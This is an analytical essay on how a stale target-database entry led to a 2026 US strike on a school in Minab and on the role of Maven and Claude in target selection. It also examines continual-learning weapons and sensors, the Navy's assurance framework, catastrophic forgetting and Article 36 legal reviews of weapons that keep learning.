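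Sources disagree on the death toll. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN story carried by KSL, cites state media as saying that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered an earlier official total of 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars estimates 157 to 168 deaths, although one passage of its record gives a minimum of 152. It has identified 123 of the dead as children.

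The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Reuters found after the strike that the school also had a website and appeared in a local business listing.

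The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. An Associated Press investigation, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), supports the main point, citing a US official who said that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years earlier but that the people developing targets did not know.

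The age of the imagery is less certain. The Decoder writes that it was seven years old and credits The New York Times, whose article of 11 March calls the data outdated without giving an age. Seven years is also the time between the analyst's note and the strike, so someone may have confused the note's age with that of the imagery. If the images dated from 2019, they should already have shown the school, because its painted walls were visible from space by 2018. Old imagery would then be a poor explanation for the error, and it would be more likely that nobody compared the images with the label.

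### The target database

The DIA's target database holds thousands of possible targets, each with its own number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The office responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, but the Post's source was not sure which. That uncertainty may help explain why the entry became outdated.

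Accounts of the label also vary. The Decoder says the old data classified the building as a naval facility. One of the Post's sources said the record listed it as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. Any of these labels would have made the building look like a military target.

The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the congressional audit office GAO had reported long-standing deficiencies by 2020. According to The Decoder, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old.

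The DIA had also historically concentrated more on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, than on Iran's navy. A record can go years without review if nobody expects to use it. The war then made the Iranian navy a leading target, which made old naval records important.

So the context stability assumption applies to records as well as models. The entry may have been right when an analyst wrote it. Using it in 2026 meant assuming that the building still served the same purpose, and the database had no reliable mechanism for checking this.

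### What Maven and Claude did

Central Command planned the campaign with Maven Smart System, which by then included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The Post's sources said that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied precise coordinates. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials likewise said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

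Claude's role is less clear. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026) describes it in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* as scanning and summarising documents. These accounts could all describe the same system, since a summary that draws an officer's attention to a building can contribute to its selection as a target without formally creating one.

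None of the accounts shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. Maven may have nominated it, raised the priority of an existing entry or only displayed that entry on a map. More than 120 House Democrats asked about this in March, Military Times reported, but the public accounts since then do not contain an answer. The building's label seems to have come from the DIA's data, and none of the accounts attributes it to Maven's image recognition, which performed badly in snow and jungle.

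### Would it have happened without machine learning?

Much of the evidence suggests that records and human checks failed. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A former senior defence official, who told the Post that the United States had spent decades building target lists for Iran, would have been surprised if the site was not already on one. Albergotti's sources agree, describing the base as a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

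Outdated data also led to a mistaken strike before such software existed. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency had too few staff for its workload.

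The Belgrade case shows that a stale record and a missed check are enough to cause such a disaster, but not that the Minab strike would have happened in a slower campaign. Three people familiar with target vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the operation's speed and scale. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report in which officials described a chain of failures that included the old intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

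Speed matters because producing targets faster does not automatically make checking them faster. Suppose 2% of records are wrong, a careful review takes two hours and catches 90% of wrong records, and the staff have 400 hours before the first strikes.

| | 200 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong records on the list | 4 | 20 |
| Targets the staff can review | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong records left after review, on average | 0.4 | 16.4 |

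The list is five times longer, but about 41 times as many wrong records remain after review. These numbers are invented, and an army could hire more reviewers or give its existing ones better tools. But the example shows that producing records faster can make an old assumption more harmful, even if the individual records are no less accurate.

A longer target list may also include more sites whose database entries have been neglected. A command that can strike only 100 sites on the first day will probably choose those its analysts have watched most closely, while one that can strike 1,000 may include minor buildings that nobody has examined for years. This may not apply to Minab, because Iran's navy was a high priority and planners might have put the base on a short list too.

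The timing of the strike weakens the argument that speed was to blame. Planners prepared the first day's targets in advance, and the analyst's note had existed since 2019, so a rushed review just before the war cannot explain why the error went uncorrected for seven years. Speed could still explain why nobody caught it at the last opportunity, particularly as planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

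According to Common Dreams' account of a July CNN report, three sources said that senior officers were warned that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date, and bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency". If that is right, the officers knew that the assumption was doubtful in general, even if they did not know about this building. Bypassing the warnings was a human decision that seems to have been influenced by the desire for speed.

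On balance, the underlying cause of the error was the stale record, which machine learning did not create. It is still uncertain whether faster targeting made the strike more likely, but the reports of skipped checks and ignored warnings make it quite plausible. It would help to know when the school was added to the final list, who last checked it, how long they spent, and how many targets they had to clear that day. The Pentagon's report may contain those facts.

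### Why a good model cannot correct a stale record

Suppose a database lists two buildings as "naval facility" and records the same size and surroundings for both, but one has since become a school. A model given only those entries receives the same input for both buildings, so it cannot distinguish them, even with more training or a larger network.

If 2% of buildings with that entry have changed their use, a perfectly calibrated model would give every building with that entry a 98% chance of being a naval facility. That figure would be accurate across the group but badly wrong for the school. Drift monitoring would not raise an alarm either, because the entry has not changed.

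Adding the date of each record's last check would let the model lower its confidence in all the older records, but it could not identify which of them were wrong. To distinguish the school from the naval facility, the model needs an input that differs between them, such as a recent photograph, a business listing or the analyst's note from 2019.

A language model that summarises documents has the same limitation, and it may make the problem harder to see. If the descriptions in five reports all came from one database entry, a summary could present them as five agreeing sources when they are only one piece of evidence. Precise coordinates can also make a target look better verified than it is. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with exact coordinates may lead operators to defer too much. In Minab, the coordinates led the missiles to the building that planners had chosen,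 but that building had been misidentified.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is reasonable for a system that receives those inputs and is instructed to compare them with the record. The military has software that compares satellite images, but according to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers normally request that comparison after they notice something odd. Reviewers who trusted the old label had little reason to request it, and it is unclear whether anyone did for Minab.

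### Dates, cross-checks and vetting

The simplest remedy is to date every important claim in a record. An entry should show when someone last confirmed what a building was used for, which may not be when someone last edited the file. A new measurement of the roof, for example, should not make a ten-year-old label look current.

Dates also help reviewers with limited time decide which records to check first. In the example of 1,000 targets, reviewing 200 at random leaves about 16 wrong records. If 16 of the 20 wrong records are among the 200 oldest, reviewing those instead leaves between five and six. But a date only helps if people act on it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, another account of CNN's reporting, describes a targeting platform that already had alerts for old intelligence, though officers could apparently proceed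 despite them. A stronger rule would block a strike on any fixed site whose use nobody had confirmed within, say, 90 days, unless a named commander overrode the block and recorded the reason.

Automatic cross-checks would address the problem more directly because they bring in new evidence. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send conflicts to a person. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, reviewers would have about 50 extra cases, a small burden compared with the harm from mistakenly striking one school. Since the Minab school had a public listing, such a check might well have flagged it.

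Checking targets against online listings would not catch every school. Many civilian sites have no website, especially in poor or isolated places, and wartime internet shutdowns can keep listings from being updated. An enemy could also add false listings to protect its bases. A match should therefore lead to a closer review, not automatic removal of the target, and the lack of a match should not count as proof that a site is military. Comparing old and new satellite images would cover more sites, but it would miss a building whose use changed without any visible change outside.

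Linking the existing databases should come first, because the United States already had the crucial information. It could have found the 2019 note without a new model by connecting the analyst's tool to the target database and requiring someone to resolve any conflict between them. MARS is supposed to automate more of this work, but it could also spread a wrong label faster if it imports old entries without their dates and sources.

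Vetting, a check on the intelligence behind each target, is optional under current US doctrine. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the command requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

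Mandatory vetting seems reasonable for fixed sites, since a building stays in place while analysts check it. Delay would be a bigger problem with a missile launcher that may move within minutes, and a rule could treat such targets separately. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the reliance on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. On this view, stricter vetting would enforce an existing duty.

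Mandatory vetting can still become a formality. People reviewed the Minab building several times without changing its entry, and another reviewer reading the same entry might have approved it again. Each vetting should require at least one recent source not derived from the target database. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval alone may not amount to control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

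All of this takes staff, and the Pentagon had been cutting some. Wes Bryant, a former official at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP that cuts there had stopped work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. People at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date. Shanahan described targeting as a neglected career and said he could barely find people to do it as early as 2017. If software lets a command propose ten times as many targets, the command needs either far more capacity to check them or a limit on how many it strikes in a day.

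## Weapons and sensors that keep learning after release

Like target records, machine-learning models can go out of date when nobody updates them. Some engineers hope to avoid this by letting models keep learning in operation. Such a model may adapt to a new season or enemy tactic, but it may also learn something false.

### The Navy's framework for learning at sea

Engineers at a US Navy aviation centre in Lakehurst, New Jersey, have tried to build safeguards around a model that keeps learning after release. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes their framework, which is meant to support automatic deck tracking on aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships. The engineers expected conditions at sea to differ from those in training, so they wanted a classifier that could retrain on board.

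Each incoming image goes to several small neural networks trained on different sets of images. Every network outputs an answer and a list of trust scores. Some scores measure the network's certainty, such as the gap between its two highest confidence values. Others measure how closely the image resembles the network's training images. A separate network, the manager, weighs the answers by their trust scores and produces the final answer.

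A shift detector checks whether the images still resemble the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder is worse at rebuilding images unlike those in its training set, so a large rebuilding error suggests that conditions have changed. A runtime monitor compares the trust scores with the system's requirements and can alert the users, start retraining or shut the system down.

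The retraining software groups uncertain images into clusters, which may become new classes. It also adds images that the system has labelled confidently to the networks' training data. Each network has two sets of weights, another name for parameters. The active weights change as the network learns, while the reserved weights stay as they are until three conditions hold:

- A human supervisor has approved the replacement, or the operators have switched off the need for approval.
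- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The current weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operators have set the system to maximise performance.

These rules are sensible, but it is hard to check at sea whether new weights meet a performance standard. Nobody has labelled the live images, so the system cannot measure its accuracy on them and has to use the trust scores instead. The monitor also stores a test set, which can show that a network has lost an old skill but not that it has learned the new conditions correctly.

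### What the Navy tests found

The engineers tested the framework on small greyscale images of handwritten digits, which they rotated to represent a change of context and blurred with random noise. As they had hoped, the shift detector's reconstruction error tended to grow as they rotated the digits further from the angles in its training set.

They then trained one classifier on 80 digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees and tested it on 1,000 images. It scored 100% on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees and 22% on digits rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. Random guessing would score 10%. The perfect score shows that accuracy need not fall outside the training range. But it is surprisingly high for a network trained on only 80 examples, so the images may have been unusually easy.

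Goodman and colleagues tested retraining in two further trials, starting with networks trained on digits rotated by 0 to 20 degrees. In the "quickly changing" trial, retraining made no significant difference. In the "slowly changing" trial, a system that replaced its old data quickly stayed accurate well beyond its original range. Confidence fell in versions that replaced data slowly or did not retrain at all, and the monitor raised an alert when the rotation reached about 50 to 60 degrees.

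The trials are weak evidence that a model can adapt to slow changes but not fast ones. The digits turned by 10 degrees per step in the "quickly changing" trial and by 5 to 20 degrees per step in the "slowly changing" one, so step size alone does not explain the different results. The paper does not report how many images the system received at each step, so the trials may also have differed in that. The engineers ran each trial only three times.

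Digits are also much simpler than ship decks, where aircraft fold their wings, block one another from view and disappear in spray. Goodman and colleagues planned to move on to images like those from the cameras that already film launches and landings. Their design includes software to predict future conditions and certify that the system will meet its requirements for a set period, but they left tests of both to later work. No test of the framework on real deck images seems to be public.

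### How learning can erase old skills

The stored test set is used to detect catastrophic forgetting, a model's tendency to lose earlier skills as it learns new ones. Forgetting happens because the model uses the same parameters for old and new tasks, and training on new data corrects only the model's errors on that data.

A model with two parameters can show how training on snow makes desert performance worse. Its output is *a* in desert and *a* + *b* in snow, and the correct outputs are 1 in desert and 3 in snow. After training on desert, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Training on snow then has to raise the sum from 1 to 3. The usual training algorithm changes both parameters equally, because they affect the snow error equally, so *a* becomes 2 and *b* becomes 1. The snow output is now correct, but the desert output has risen from 1 to 2.

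The values *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 would have been right in both places, but the snow data gave no reason to prefer them. Mixing stored desert examples into the training would have led the algorithm to those values. A deployed system therefore needs storage for old data, and someone has to decide which old contexts to keep data from.

### How a model can teach itself mistakes

A model that learns from its own labels can also reinforce its errors. A hypothetical heat sensor shows when this kind of learning works and when it fails. Trucks give readings from 0 to 4 and tanks from 8 to 12, and the model labels anything above 6 a tank. Each night, it moves the cutoff to halfway between the average reading it labeled a truck that day and the average reading it labeled a tank.

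If warmer weather raises every reading by 1 each day, the model's labels stay correct and retraining moves the cutoff up with the readings. After eight days, trucks read 8 to 12, tanks read 16 to 20, and the cutoff is 14. But if the readings rise by 8 in a single day, the cutoff is still 6 and the model labels every truck a tank. Retraining on those labels cannot correct the mistake, because no reading has the label "truck". A shift detector would flag the tanks, because their readings are new, but it would miss the trucks, because their readings now match those tanks used to give.

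The model that adapted gradually can also fail. If the unit flies back to a cold region overnight, tanks read 8 to 12 again, below the new cutoff of 14, so the model labels them trucks. The Navy's use of several networks could help, because one of them might still suit the old conditions, provided the manager selects it.

An enemy could exploit gradual learning by changing its decoys a little each day. Each day's model might pass a comparison with the previous day's, even as the small changes add up to a large one. The system should therefore also compare each version with the last one that people approved.

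Another common safeguard is to pull the adapting model back towards a frozen copy of the original. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) warns that this can be harmful if the frozen copy has itself failed under the new conditions. In the sudden warming, for example, the original model labels every truck a tank. The paper proposes weakening the pull when the frozen copy's uncertainty suggests it is unreliable. This should help when the copy is uncertain, but may not when it is confidently wrong.

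### Later results from defence robotics

The most relevant later result comes from robots. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for defence and other dangerous work, such as clearing explosive devices. The company Skylark Labs led the project, with researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

In one study, robots keep learning after release by storing actions that worked in a separate memory, without ever retraining their main networks. When a robot meets a slight variation on a familiar task, such as a heavier load or a more distant object, it adapts a stored action to the new scene. If the adapted action works, the robot stores it too. This raised the robots' success rate on a series of varied tasks from 74.0% to 87.9%.

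In separate simulations, learning later tasks lowered performance on earlier ones by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 points for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. This is good evidence that a frozen core reduces forgetting, although the developers tested their own system. They also limited it to variations on known skills, leaving out unfamiliar tasks and the correction of failures.

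A frozen core does not make the whole system a fixed model, because each new memory can change what the robot does.

The method may also transfer poorly to target recognition. A robot can often detect whether it has picked up an object, and so check its own action. A recogniser that labels a truck "military" usually gets no such feedback, and even a missile hit on the truck does not show who was inside.

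### Legal reviews of weapons that learn

When the model is part of a weapon, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires a legal review. Under it, states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) notes that more than 170 states are parties to the treaty but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but review weapons anyway.

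Because the law may prohibit a weapon in only some circumstances, reviewers can approve it with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed, driverless vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. Reviewers could give commanders a checklist of conditions for its use, or restrict an AI weapon to stable and predictable environments. Like a test score, legal approval would then depend on the context stability assumption.

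Buchan would also require reviews of software that helps people choose targets, such as Lavender, because it directly affects a force's ability to attack. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it could leave unreviewed some of the software whose data are most likely to change meaning during a war.

If a weapon keeps learning in use, it is unclear when its review expires. Buchan argues that a new review is necessary only after a "material change", such as when software that defends a network starts attacking the enemy's. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Australia's official guide goes further and extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their time in service. For a weapon that learns in operation, these positions may differ little in practice, because someone has to keep checking the weapon to know whether it has changed materially.

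Periodic reviews have a serious gap. If a weapon learns something unlawful on Monday and the next review is on Friday, it may spend four days acting on behaviour that nobody has reviewed. McFarland and Assaad, who have studied how the law applies to such weapons, propose a condition that would close the gap. Each review must cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn to do before the next review. In symbols,

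R(M, t) ⊆ L

where M is the weapon's current model, t is the time until the next review, R(M, t) is the set of behaviours it could reasonably reach in that time, and L is the set of lawful behaviours. A state can meet the condition by limiting what the weapon learns or by reviewing it more often.

Suppose a recogniser wrongly marks 1% of civilian vehicles as targets, and reviewers decide that it must never exceed 3%. (No treaty sets such a figure.) Software prevents each day's learning from changing the model's answers for more than 0.5% of civilian vehicles. The error rate after *d* days is then at most

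1% + 0.5% × *d*

so the next review must take place within four days. If a hundred drones learn separately and each review takes an hour, reviewers would need 25 hours a day to keep up.

The calculation also assumes that the civilian vehicles stay the same. If the drones move to a region with unfamiliar buses, the approved version may already be wrong about far more than 1% of them. Limiting how much a model changes limits only the errors that learning adds, and the new context can add others. A weapon that learns must meet the condition, but meeting it is not enough to keep the weapon reliable.

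### Improving at a task or changing the legal risk

McFarland and Assaad would not require a new review for every change. They distinguish optimising, which means getting better at a fixed goal without raising the risk of unlawful behaviour, from learning that raises that risk. For example, a weapon that learns to aim ahead of a moving vehicle still has the goal of locating and shooting its target. But they would not allow it to learn to fire closer to civilians than the original review considered, even if that would destroy more targets.

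The distinction is right in principle, because a fixed goal is a poor guide to risk, but it is difficult to apply. In the example given, aiming ahead of a vehicle changes where missed shots land. This may not matter on an empty road, but near a busy junction it could endanger people who would have been safe under the old method. The same change could therefore count as optimisation in one place and need a new review in another.

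An update can also lower one measure of risk while raising another. Suppose a recogniser scans 10,000 civilian vehicles before and after an update.

| Wrongly marked as military | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Of 9,500 cars and trucks | 95 | 57 |
| Of 500 buses | 5 | 20 |
| All vehicles | 100 | 77 |
| People inside, at 2 per car or truck and 40 per bus | 390 | 914 |

The update reduces the number of wrongly marked vehicles by 23% but more than doubles the number of people in those vehicles. It would pass a check that tracked only the overall error rate. Reviewers would have to list in advance every group whose risk must not rise, and they might leave out bus passengers.

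A limit on a weapon is easier to enforce when ordinary instruments can measure it. Software outside the learned model can stop a weapon from leaving a defined area, firing after a set time or making more than a set number of attacks. A minimum distance from civilians is harder to enforce because the weapon first has to recognise the civilians, and learning after release may have changed how it does so.

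A weapon could also be allowed to learn only when not to attack. McFarland and Assaad cite the legal scholar Boothby, who considers it acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians more reliably but not to loosen the limits set for it. Engineers could enforce this by keeping the approved model frozen beside the learning one and allowing an attack only when the outputs of both permit it. Learning could then prevent attacks but never lead to one that the approved model would have ruled out for the same input. However, the weapon could not learn to attack a tank that the approved model fails to recognise, and armies often want weapons to learn for this purpose.

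The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by the US Army lawyers McKee and Colclough, describes a 2025 symposium where participants imagined an enemy putting tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognised them. The weapons might need an update within hours. Under Army policy, soldiers who substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or expected effects need a new legal opinion from a central office. McKee and Colclough think that office cannot keep pace. They suggest approving a base system centrally and letting lawyers in the theatre review its modifications. They also want the Army to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a review.

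As with the striped trucks in Ukraine, a model retrained on tanks with tyres might also mark civilian vehicles that share the new feature, such as a truck carrying tyres. Even if the weapon's purpose seems unchanged, the need for a full review should therefore depend on how the retrained model performs on civilian vehicles.

International negotiators have also struggled with the wording. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, would have states ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. In September 2026 the group's chair used "material" throughout a revised draft, saying that words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The new word is not obviously clearer,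 because it still does not define how much change is too much. In November, countries declined to start negotiating a treaty and agreed to keep talking until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

### What three designs need in order to be trusted

An armed force can keep a model fixed, replace it with newly tested versions, or let it update itself within limits.

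| Design | Needed before release | Needed during use | Handles worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Tests across the expected conditions | A way to notice that conditions have left the operating envelope | Any lasting change that affects accuracy |
| Fixed model, replaced after testing | The same tests, and a way to repeat them quickly | Recent labelled data, and a record of which version each unit has | Change that outpaces the replacement cycle |
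| Model that updates itself within limits | Evidence about every version the limits allow | Checks that do not rely on its own labels, and an approved version to return to | Sudden change that makes its own labels wrong |

A fixed model is the easiest to certify. It is a good choice where conditions rarely change, but a poor one for a recogniser that an enemy is trying to fool.

People can correct a model while keeping each version fixed by replacing it with a new version after testing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a process for the US Department of Defense that could support this design. Developers request and record each modification, including retraining, and reassess the system at regular intervals and after major changes. Each program decides how often to reassess and which changes count as major.

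*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, argues that a system that must be certified from scratch after every patch cannot keep pace with weekly updates. It recommends tools that automatically produce a dated record of what changed and the evidence for it. Zheng and colleagues add that if a new component still meets the agreed requirements for connecting to the rest of the system, engineers may need to recheck only that component. Engineers would still need to test a new recogniser itself, including in snow, because a dated record cannot establish that it works there.

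A model that updates itself needs the most evidence, because testers have to approve a range of possible models instead of one. The Navy framework can replace models with or without human approval. A person who decides on each replacement still needs test results to judge it by, and if no one does, the software's own checks have to be good enough. Kapusta and colleagues call learning after release "internal drift", a useful term because the model is another thing that may have changed since the tests.

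### How the speed of change affects the choice

How quickly the context changes largely determines whether a force can use the safer designs. Suppose a recogniser is 90% accurate when its developers collect the training data, and its users require at least 80%. The developers need two weeks to train and test a new version, and they release one every four weeks. Each version's data are therefore six weeks old when its replacement arrives.

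| Accuracy lost per week | Fixed model falls to 80% after | Lowest accuracy with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 100 weeks | 89.4% |
| 1 point | 10 weeks | 84% |
| 5 points | 2 weeks | 60% |

At the slowest rate, a fixed model lasts almost two years, and replacing it often would add work and new risks for little benefit. At one point a week, a fixed model soon fails, but regular replacement keeps the recogniser above its requirement. At five points a week, neither approach meets the requirement, so the force would have to shorten the replacement cycle, as Ukrainian developers have done, or let the model learn in operation.

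Learning in operation can help only if the model's own labels stay mostly correct between updates, or if correct labels arrive from elsewhere. In the invented heat-sensor example, the sensor labels everything correctly when readings rise by up to 2 units between updates, but mislabels every truck when they rise by 6 or more. Self-labelling is therefore most useful when change is too fast for people to follow but still gradual from one update to the next. Weather may change this way over a few weeks, but the change is abrupt if an enemy puts tyres on all its tanks overnight.

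The limits that make such a model acceptable also slow its learning. In the legal example, learning could change the model's answers for at most 2% of civilian vehicles between reviews. If new conditions required different answers for 10% of them, adapting would take at least 20 days and five review periods. Raising the limit would speed up learning but force reviewers to approve a much wider range of behaviour. The case for letting a weapon update itself is strongest when its operating context changes fast, but that is also when McFarland and Assaad's condition is hardest to meet.

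How soon someone can check a system's answers matters as much as speed. If a deck tracker loses an aircraft, the crew can see where the aircraft is and correct the tracker within seconds. Those corrections are independent labels, so the tracker could reasonably learn from them even in fast-changing conditions. A weapon that chooses targets rarely gets reliable corrections, and a mistake may kill someone before any arrive. For such weapons, replacing the model with a tested version seems better than letting it keep learning, even if this leaves the model somewhat out of date, because people can narrow the weapon's permitted use while they prepare the next version.

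None of the three designs works at first after a sudden change. When tanks first appear with tyres on them, a fixed model does not recognise them, a periodically replaced model has no replacement ready, and a self-updating model has no correct labels to learn from. The crew has to find the tanks itself until someone has labelled enough new images to train and test an update.
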